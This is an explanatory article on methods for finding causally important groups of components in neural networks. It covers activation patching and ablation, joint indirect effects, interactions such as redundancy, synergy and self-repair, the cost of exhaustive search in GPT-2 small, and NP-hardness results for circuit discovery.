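# Search methods for causally important groups of components in neural networks

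## Components, interventions and indirect effects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work involves picking one behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb, and finding the parts responsible for it. The simplest approach is to change one part at a time and observe the output. That often isn't enough, because a behaviour can depend on several parts at once, so researchers have to look for a group. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, too many to test one by one in any model of realistic size, so researchers have developed various search methods. Most of these use some version of a measurement called the indirect effect.

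### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token's identity and a vector for its position in the text, and each layer then adds its output to it.

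Each layer contains two blocks. The first holds several attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Each head reads the stream, computes an output and adds it back to the stream. If xᵢ is the stream entering the attention block of layer i, and hᵢⱼ is the j-th head in that block, the stream leaving the block is xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ). The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and adds its output in the same way. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these methods were tested on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

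A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, such as a whole layer, an attention head or a neuron (a single entry in one of the network's internal vectors). A component's activation is its value on a given input. A component can also be a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations found by a separately trained network, usually a sparse autoencoder.

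*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the choice of component size as a trade-off. Layers are few and easy to test, but everything the model computes has to pass through them. Replacing a layer's whole output with its output on another text therefore makes the model behave as if it had read that other text, which reveals very little. Neurons are much finer, but there are a great many of them, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Groups of neurons or heads fall between these two extremes.

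### One intervention, step by step

An intervention replaces a component's activation with another value while the model runs. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with subject–verb agreement. Take the prompt "The key", after which "is" should be more likely than "are", and a second prompt, "The keys", for which the opposite holds. The output measure is m = p(is) − p(are), the difference between the two probabilities. To test one neuron:

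1. Run the model on "The keys" and save the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The key", change nothing, and record m.
3. Run the model on "The key" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the saved one. Everything after the neuron computes as usual from the altered value.
4. Record m again and compare.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the untouched run gives "is" a probability of 0.70 and "are" 0.10, so that m = 0.60. With the neuron overwritten the figures are 0.50 and 0.25, and m falls to 0.25. The neuron's indirect effect is the difference, 0.35. In general, for a component Z with a replacement value z′,

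IE(Z) = m(x) − m(x; do(Z = z′)),

where x is the input and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced on the model.

The word "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The indirect effect is the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin.

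Vig and colleagues also let the mediator be a set of neurons or heads changed concurrently, which is the step from components to groups. For a group S, the joint indirect effect is

v(S) = m(x) − m(x; do(Zᵢ = zᵢ′ for every i in S)),

averaged over many prompts. All members take their replacement values in the same run. A member in a late layer gets its saved value whatever has happened to the members before it, while components outside the group recompute from whatever reaches them. Nothing guarantees that v(S) equals the sum of the members' separate effects.

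Throughout, m is defined so that a higher value means more of the behaviour. **A positive v(S) then means that the group contributes to the behaviour**, and a negative one means that the group works against it. The literature doesn't follow a single convention. A diagram in the survey by Mueller and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order to the survey's own formula, and Vig and colleagues use a ratio. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", for which GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To calculate a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, give the neuron the value it has for "man", divide the new ratio by the old one and subtract 1, so a neuron that doubled the ratio would score 1. These scores can't be compared directly with differences in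 probability.

For the output measure, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the difference between two logits over a difference between probabilities. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and so, roughly, to the logits. Probabilities respond unevenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. If importance is measured by probability, a head that adds the same amount to a logit in two runs can therefore look trivial in one and decisive in the other. However, a change that merely damages the model also shrinks the logit difference, so the paper advises checking each answer's score separately.

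### What to put in the activation's place

The replacement value z′ need not come from "The keys". Researchers call the intervention patching when z′ comes from another input, and ablation when z′ is a constant such as zero or an average. The choice affects which components look important, so v(S) is hard to interpret without knowing how z′ was chosen.

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and what the model recalls about it. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that register the language, and may leave the factual recall unchanged. Patching a component that is essential to both prompts in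 the same way has no effect. Mueller and colleagues therefore call this kind of intervention precise but low in recall. It also requires someone to write pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, unless the data already come in pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score answers), uses the preferred and the rejected answer to the same question, and uses zero ablation only when no such pair exists.

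Zero ablation removes a component's entire contribution, whether or not it concerned the task. It therefore detects more effects, including some unrelated to the task. In the agreement example, Mueller and colleagues point out that ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the probability of "is" even if the neuron has nothing to do with grammar. Zero is also an odd value to choose, because a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero and later components may depend on it.

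In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with their averages over a set of sentences. An average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences and removes whatever varies, so the choice of sentences matters. Every sentence in the task repeats one name, and averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over similar sentences with three different names.

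Two other options are the activation from a random other input and noise. Mueller and colleagues describe the first as a mean over a sample of one. Noise needs no second prompt, but the result can be sensitive to its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise on the input is only slightly weaker than in the study that introduced the method.

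### Necessary and sufficient groups

A large v(S) shows that changing the group disturbs the behaviour, so the model needs the group's normal activations on these inputs. It does not show whether the group is enough by itself, which can be tested in two ways that can give different results.

One option is to reverse the patch. Instead of putting activations from the altered prompt into the normal run (noising), the researcher puts the group's normal activations into a run on the altered prompt (denoising) and sees whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can give different results, using a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron one layer later combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The altered prompts are random words. Noising shows that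 the head, the neuron and the embeddings (initial vectors) of the two words are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already contains everything the head passed on to it.

The stricter test runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces every component *outside* the group S. The neuron in the Nobel example fails this test on its own, because the input it gets from the head is now wrong. If N is the set of all components, the group passes when v(N∖S), the joint effect of everything except S, is close to zero. Both tests therefore evaluate the same function v, one on the group and the other on its complement.

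A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, claimed to be responsible for a behaviour. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated or patched. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for predicting which name completes a sentence. The full model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the full model's performance.

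A cruder version of Wang and colleagues' circuit scored even better, with a gap of only 0.1. It left out the heads that push against the right answer and the backup heads that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the heads that push against the right answer as an unsolved problem for this kind of measurement, because a circuit that misses half of the helpful components can still score well if it also misses the harmful ones.

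Faithfulness also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the same task on variants of the sentences used to find each one. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Nor does faithfulness stop a circuit from being too large, and the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. Hence minimality: nothing in the circuit should be superfluous. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual check as ablating components of the circuit at random and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues had a more careful version, which allows for a component that matters only when others are missing. Let F(C) be the performance of circuit C.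 For each component i in C they looked for some set K of other members such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {i})) − F(C∖K)|

is large, meaning that the removal of i makes a difference once K has gone. Every component in their circuit passed, though for the weakest ones the difference was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass a check for redundant parts without being the smallest possible. Suppose that component a can produce a behaviour alone, and that b and c can produce it only together. The group {b, c} has no redundant parts, but {a} is smaller. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use "minimality" to mean either having few redundant parts or having as few parts as high faithfulness allows. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers in most circuit studies don't claim to have found the smallest group.

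### The search problem

There are two ways to state what a search is looking for. The first fixes a size limit k and asks for the group with the greatest effect:

maximise v(S) over all groups S with at most k members.

The limit is "at most k" because adding a component that works against the behaviour can lower v(S), so the best group may have fewer than k members. Vig and colleagues posed essentially this problem for attention heads and noted that it is computationally hard.

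The second fixes how much of the behaviour has to survive and asks for the smallest group that keeps it:

minimise |S| over all groups S for which |v(N∖S)| ≤ ε,

where |S| is the number of members and ε is the loss that the researcher will accept. Someone who doesn't want to commit to a single ε can trace the whole curve of performance against size. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest reading results this way, and consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from a tenth of them.

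The two problems can have different answers even in a network of two components. If the behaviour needs both A and B, replacing either one destroys it. With k = 1, A alone is then a solution to the first problem, while the solution to the second contains both. If A or B alone is enough, v({A}) and v({B}) are both zero, so a search for the first problem finds nothing at k = 1, while a search for the second returns whichever of the two it finds first.

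## Why a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects

If effects simply added up, finding the best group would be easy. A researcher could measure each component once and keep the ones with the highest scores. How far a pair departs from this is its interaction:

I(A, B) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}).

Two heads in the same layer that write directly to the logits have an interaction close to zero, because the residual stream adds their outputs together. For most pairs, the interaction can be larger, because a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, and each block rescales the stream before reading it. Even without these nonlinearities, the effects of two components on the same path can overlap. If B only passes on what it gets from A, then replacing A, B or both changes the output by the same amount,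 so adding their individual effects counts that change twice.

### Redundancy, synergy and cancellation

Two components are redundant if either one alone can produce the behaviour, and synergistic if they produce it only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such cases as logic gates: an OR gate needs one of its inputs, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs' contributions. Suppose a gate with inputs A and B raises the output measure by 0.60 (an invented number) when both are working. The table gives the drop from replacing inputs (noising) and the gain from restoring them (denoising).

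| Gate | Replace A | Replace B | Replace both | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ADDER | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Noising components combined by OR gives the same pattern of effects as denoising components combined by AND, and vice versa. A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects therefore points to redundancy under noising and to synergy under denoising. Some papers don't distinguish the two and use "synergy" for any joint effect that exceeds the sum.

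Wang and colleagues found several copies of each type of head in their GPT-2 small circuit, but they think training is unlikely to favour perfect duplicates. They suggest that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a narrow slice of the training data. For example, two heads that do different jobs across all text may do the same job on sentences about Mary and John.

They also found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the MLPs after the first. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report a similar pattern in image networks, where ablating single units changes performance little or not at all, while ablating groups does more damage. This is limited evidence of redundancy, because many small effects could add up to a large one. To show redundancy, a study has to compare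 the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

Synergy arises wherever one component depends on another. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, four heads steer three others away from the repeated name, and those three copy the remaining name. The steering has an effect only through the copying heads, which depend on it to select the right name.

Cancellation happens when components push the output in opposite directions. It can occur without any interaction between them. Effects of 0.30 and −0.20 add up to 0.10, so the pair has a smaller effect than either component alone. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, two heads partly cancel the effect of others by pushing against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid heavy penalties for confident wrong answers.

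Opposing components interact when one responds to the other's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Removing the components that make the prediction therefore also removes the suppression.

In newer models this kind of opposition seems to be routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions, −1 for opposite ones) to compare the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer responds to the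 first. It reverses some directions almost completely and reinforces others.

GPT-2 lacks this pattern. Much of the evidence about groups of components comes from GPT-2, so it may understate how much neighbouring layers cancel each other in other models. But Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of vectors, not their effects on the output, so it's unclear how much of the opposition would show up in v.

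### An example with four components

Take a network with components a, b, c and d (again with invented numbers). Separately, v({a}) = 0.30, v({b}) = v({c}) = 0.05 and v({d}) = −0.20. Replacing b and c together gives v({b, c}) = 0.60. All other effects add. The six pairs are then:

| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| a, c | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| a, d | 0.10 | 0.10 |
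| **b, c** | **0.10** | **0.60** |
| b, d | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| c, d | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The best pair is b and c, although each looks weak alone. Choosing components by their separate scores means picking a first, then b or c, for a combined effect of 0.35. This misses the 0.50 interaction between b and c, which can't be inferred from the four separate measurements.

With no limit on size, the best group is {a, b, c}, with an effect of 0.90. Adding d lowers the effect to 0.70, which is also the effect of replacing everything.

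Because v measures the effect of replacing components in a normal run, numbers like these would typically mean that b and c back each other up. If v instead measured the effect of restoring components in an altered run, the same numbers would mean that b and c work only together. The search is equally hard in both cases.

### Summed and joint effects in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 on prompts about nurses and other professions. They added up the separate effects of all the neurons at the profession word and compared the sum with the effect of replacing all those neurons at once, which amounts to swapping the word itself. The next paragraphs explain the last column of the table, which isn't in their paper.

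| GPT-2 version | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ceiling without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | about 900 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | about 54 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | about 32 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | about 7 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | about 17 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons "combine synergistically". That may be right, but their measure would make a group's effect differ from the sum of its members' effects even if the neurons acted independently. It scores an effect as the factor by which the ratio of "he" to "she" changes, minus 1. If two independent neurons each double the ratio, their separate scores sum to 2, but together they quadruple the ratio and score 3. With ten such neurons, the sum is 10 and the joint effect is 1,023.

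If independent neurons have effects e₁, e₂ and so on, their joint effect is the product of the factors (1 + eᵢ), minus 1. Since 1 + e is never larger than exp(e), the joint effect can't exceed exp(Σeᵢ) − 1. For GPT-2 small that limit is exp(4.0) − 1, or about 54, so multiplication alone could account for almost half of the joint effect. It could account for all of the joint effect in the distilled model, but less than a tenth in the large and XL models.

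Even that doesn't establish an interaction in the larger models, because the ceiling applies to a single prompt and the published figures are averages over nearly 3,000 prompts. A few prompts with large effects can greatly raise the average joint effect while hardly changing the average sum. For example, if the separate effects in GPT-2 large summed to 5.55 on 38% of the prompts and to zero on the rest, the average sum would be 2.1, as reported, but independent neurons could still produce an average joint effect of about 97. Effects do vary a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the joint effect averaged 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones. The averages therefore can't show whether the choice of measure explains the whole gap.

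It would help to measure effects by the logarithm of the ratio, which is the difference between the logits of "he" and "she". Each doubling then adds 0.69 whether or not another neuron has also doubled the ratio, so any remaining gap between the joint effect and the sum would be a real interaction. If all prompts behaved alike, GPT-2 small would have a joint effect of about 4.7 and a sum of at most 4.0, a much smaller difference than 112.3 against 4.0. The sum might even exceed the joint effect on some prompts, because neurons in successive layers pass on much of the same information and the sum counts it again at each layer. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other measures, but not this comparison.

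A gap on the log scale also would not show that the neurons are synergistic in the stricter sense. When a researcher gives one neuron its value for "man", thousands of others still have their values for "nurse". The neuron's effect may be small because it signals "man" only in combination with other neurons, or because the unchanged neurons are enough to signal "nurse" without it.

For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues tested heads on a different task, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They concluded that heads work mostly independently. However, the effects in this task are so small that multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. Swapping the pronoun in GPT-2 small has a total effect of 0.25, and independent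 heads whose effects sum to 0.25 could reach at most 0.28 together. Much of the contrast between neurons and heads could therefore come from the size of the effects. Particular heads could also interact strongly even though the totals nearly match, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

### Self-repair

Sometimes a component looks unimportant because other components change their output when it is removed, an effect called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had compensated, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup heads. In the intact model, only four of these closely resembled the removed heads. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated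 name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

To test whether their circuit included all such backups, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left. If the circuit lacks a backup, the two should perform differently. Random sets produced small gaps, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. The circuit evidently omits mechanisms in GPT-2 small that perform the task or work against it.

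Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness, but they have no direct evidence.

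The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, it measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token when everything else stays fixed. It also measured the total effect, which is the drop in that logit after ablating the layer and corresponds to v. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers.

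When a layer was ablated, later layers partly compensated for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The two responses have different consequences for a search. Suppose that component A adds 1.0 to a logit, and that component B makes up for 70% of the loss when A goes:

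- **B is a backup.** It adds nothing until A is gone, and then adds 0.7. So v({A}) = 0.3, v({B}) = 0 and v({A, B}) = 1.0.
- **B is an opponent.** It subtracts 0.7 as long as A is there, and nothing otherwise. So v({A}) = 0.3, v({B}) = −0.7 and v({A, B}) = 0.3.

A looks equally weak in both cases, and the interaction is 0.7 in both. But a researcher can detect a backup only after removing A, whereas an opponent's negative effect is measurable from the start.

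*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues, from tests on four instruction-tuned models and the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, that self-repair is generally the release of an opposition that already existed in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both responses in Pythia-410M. As it removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one by one, the net response of the backup heads grew, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Once suppression reaches zero, it can't fall further, so the next removal should reduce performance more than the earlier ones did. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't trigger the backup response, which suggests that the backups react to something less direct than the missing input.

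Other measurements from 2026 differ on how common self-repair is. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time, in each of several models. This destroyed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 large) and 63.7% of the gain on repeated text. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the study also ablated the rest of the larger group they belong to. The effects of ablating the five heads and ablating the rest added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. This is the AND pattern in the table of gates, where losing either part causes most of the damage, although some overlap is unavoidable because no group can destroy much more than 100% of the gain.

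*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups in four models by removing a circuit for telling living things from non-living ones and repeating the search on what remained. The best circuits it found had a faithfulness close to zero. This is good evidence against a compact backup, but the paper acknowledges that a large, diffuse one could have escaped the search.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns self-repair into a way of finding backups. It starts from a known set P of heads, ablates them, and ranks every other head u by how much its own effect has grown. In the notation used here, the growth is

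[v(P ∪ {u}) − v(P)] − v({u}),

which is the interaction between u and P. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the paper also reports results for eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In the four-component example, removing b would raise the effect of c from 0.05 to 0.55 and leave a and d unchanged, so c would stand out immediately. But somebody has to supply P, and with a separate effect of only 0.05, b gives no reason to start there.

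## Exhaustive search over groups: cost and hardness

A search that tests every possible group needs no starting point, and interactions can't mislead it because it measures every joint effect directly. The four-component example has only 15 groups, so a researcher could measure them all, but with more components the number of tests becomes a problem.

In published papers, an "exhaustive search" usually tests every single component rather than every group. Mueller and colleagues use the term for any search that scores every candidate on a finite list and keeps the highest scorers. Testing N components one at a time takes N interventions. This requires no theory about where in the network a behaviour comes from, and it finds every component that has a large effect of its own. But it doesn't measure joint effects, so it would miss a pair of components that affects the behaviour only when both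 are changed together. A search over all groups takes 2ᴺ − 1 interventions, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers have rarely extended exhaustive search to sets of neurons or heads.

### Counting the groups in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 144! / (k! (144 − k)!) possible groups of k heads. The table assumes 1,000 tests per second, where each test is one forward pass on one prompt.

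| Heads in the group | Number of groups | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 0.14 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 17 million | 4.8 hours |
| 5 | 481 million | 5.6 days |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 129 days |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 119 years |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 24,000 years |
| 26 | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ years |
| Any number | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |

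Testing every pair or triple is therefore easy in a model of this size, and testing every group of five is slow but possible. Testing every group of 26, the size of the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, is infeasible. Hardware a thousand times faster would cut the time for groups of ten to 24 years, but groups of 26 would still take about 10¹⁵ years.

These figures are also too low for a real experiment, because a group's effect is averaged over many prompts. With 3,000 prompts, about as many as Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias, testing all pairs would take 8.6 hours instead of ten seconds, and testing all triples would take 17 days. Some researchers also intervene on a head at one token position at a time, which turns 144 candidates into 2,160 on a 15-token prompt.

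Mueller and colleagues point out that larger models have more components and need more computation per run, both of which increase the total computation for a search. If a model has ten times as many heads as GPT-2 small and each run takes ten times as much computation, testing every head once takes 100 times as much computation, and testing every pair takes about 1,000 times as much.

A small effect for a large group does not rule out the smaller groups inside it. Some components work against the behaviour, as d does in the four-component example, so a smaller group that leaves them out can have a larger effect. If adding a component never lowered a group's effect, a search could test a large group, find a small effect, and skip every group inside it.

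Exhaustive search is still practical on a short list. Twenty candidates form about a million groups, which take 17 minutes to test on one prompt at the same speed. Thirty candidates take 12 days and forty take 35 years. A researcher could, for example, test every combination of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks in under five hours. However, the search covers only the components on the list, and a list based on individual effects could easily leave out b and c.

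### What the published cost estimates include

In an appendix to their survey, Mueller and colleagues estimate how many passes through the model each search method needs. The middle column below gives their estimates for exhaustive search. Here ℓ is the number of layers, d is the length of each layer's output vector, and f is the number of features in one sparse autoencoder. The O notation ignores constant factors. The last column applies the formulas to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, assuming 20,000 features per autoencoder.

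| What is searched | Passes needed | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | O(ℓ) | 12 |
| Neurons | O(ℓ · d) | 9,216 |
| Sets of neurons | O(2^(ℓ · d)) | about 10²⁷⁷⁴ |
| Autoencoder features | O(ℓ · f) | 240,000 |
| Arbitrary directions in activation space | not applicable | infinitely many |

A preprint of the survey by Mueller and colleagues describes trying every combination of neurons as "less tractable, but still theoretically possible". Trying every combination of arbitrary directions is impossible even in theory, because directions form a continuous space. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by producing a finite list of directions, called features. However, the estimate for features counts only the passes needed to test them one at a time. Testing every group of features would take 2^(ℓ · f) passes, far more than for neurons.

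The estimates leave out training time, which is a large omission for autoencoders. According to Mueller and colleagues, training one can take more than a day on a single high-end graphics processor, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and a full search needs one for each layer. Their figure for clustering, one test per cluster, also excludes forming the clusters. The formulas don't include the number of prompts or the compute needed for a single pass either, so they are better for judging how a method scales within one model than for estimating how much compute an experiment would need.

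### Could a better algorithm avoid the enumeration?

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be quick to solve. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route between two cities without trying every possible route. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons, and treated each neuron as a component.

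Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems belong to NP, and decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for the hardest of them. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

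To show that a new problem is NP-hard, one disguises a known hard problem as an instance of it. The 2024 preprint by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham uses the clique problem, which asks whether a set of people contains k who all know each other. The following simplified construction shows how this works for k = 3:

1. An input neuron, set to 1, feeds one neuron for each person, and these neurons all switch on.
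2. Each pair of people who know each other gets a neuron of its own, which switches on only if both of their neurons are on.
3. The output neuron gives 1 if at least three pair neurons are on, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at least three pairs of people know each other, so the full network outputs 1. We want a circuit of at most eight neurons that still outputs 1 when everything else is removed. The input and output neurons take two of the eight places, and the output needs three pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three people. Three people can form three different pairs only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when the network contains three such people. For a clique of k people, the limit is 2 + k + k(k − 1)/2 neurons, and a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

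Adolfi and colleagues analysed many such questions. Each has a local version, in which the circuit only has to work on given inputs, and a global version, in which it has to work on every possible input.

| Question | Given inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that gives the network's output on its own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
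| Is there a small set that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that produces a target output when patched? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size and one neuron it can't lose | polynomial time | open |
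| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | polynomial time | open |

The question about removal resembles the first search problem, finding a small group with a large effect. The questions about sufficient and patched circuits resemble the second, finding the smallest group that preserves the behaviour, with no loss allowed.

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed answer can be checked quickly. To check a circuit on one input, a researcher runs it once and compares its output with the full network's. Checking it on all inputs could take an enormous number of runs, and the global question about sufficient circuits belongs to a class, Σ₂ᵖ, that is probably harder than NP. The difference could matter in practice because any NP-complete problem can be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem for which good general-purpose solvers exist. Adolfi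 and colleagues suggest using those solvers for the local questions, but they haven't tried this on a trained network, and a large language model would produce a huge satisfiability problem.

They also argue that the gap between local and global questions partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail elsewhere. The gap explains why finding a globally faithful circuit is hard. But a circuit chosen on a narrow set of prompts can fail on others even when the search was easy, so such failures are weak evidence about computational complexity.

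### Small circuits, shallow networks and approximate answers

Hard problems sometimes become manageable when some quantity is small. Suppose that a search for k heads among n needed about 2ᵏ × n tests. For k = 10 and n = 144, that would be 147,456 tests, which would take two and a half minutes at 1,000 tests a second, compared with 24,000 years for trying every group. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind, whose running time can grow very fast with k but only polynomially with n. Trying every group is not such an algorithm, because the number of tests grows roughly as nᵏ, so each additional head in the group multiplies it by a factor that depends on n.

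Adolfi and colleagues prove that the main circuit questions are W[1]-hard, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely even when the circuit is small and the network has few layers. The network of acquaintances shows why. It has four layers however many people there are, and the circuit's size depends only on k, yet finding the circuit is still as hard as finding a clique. So the search isn't necessarily easy just because the behaviour depends on a few neurons.

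The main questions remain hard even when an imperfect answer is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to return a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, and algorithms that get as close to the smallest size as the user likes in exchange for more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic guarantee, such as that an algorithm is always fast and usually right. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation still leaves open the possibility, for at least some of the questions, of efficiently finding a circuit within some fixed factor of the smallest size, such as twice as large.

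Circuit researchers usually accept a different kind of imperfection, a loss of ε in the output. Adolfi and colleagues leave that kind of approximation for future work. Tolerating some loss doesn't remove the difficulty in every network. The acquaintance network outputs only 0 or 1, so any tolerance below 1 allows exactly the same circuits as zero tolerance. Tolerance might still help in language models, whose outputs vary continuously.

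### Questions with efficient answers

Adolfi and colleagues get an efficient algorithm by relaxing the requirement that a circuit be minimal. Their algorithm finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron, called a breaking point, whose removal would stop it from doing so. The other neurons may be superfluous.

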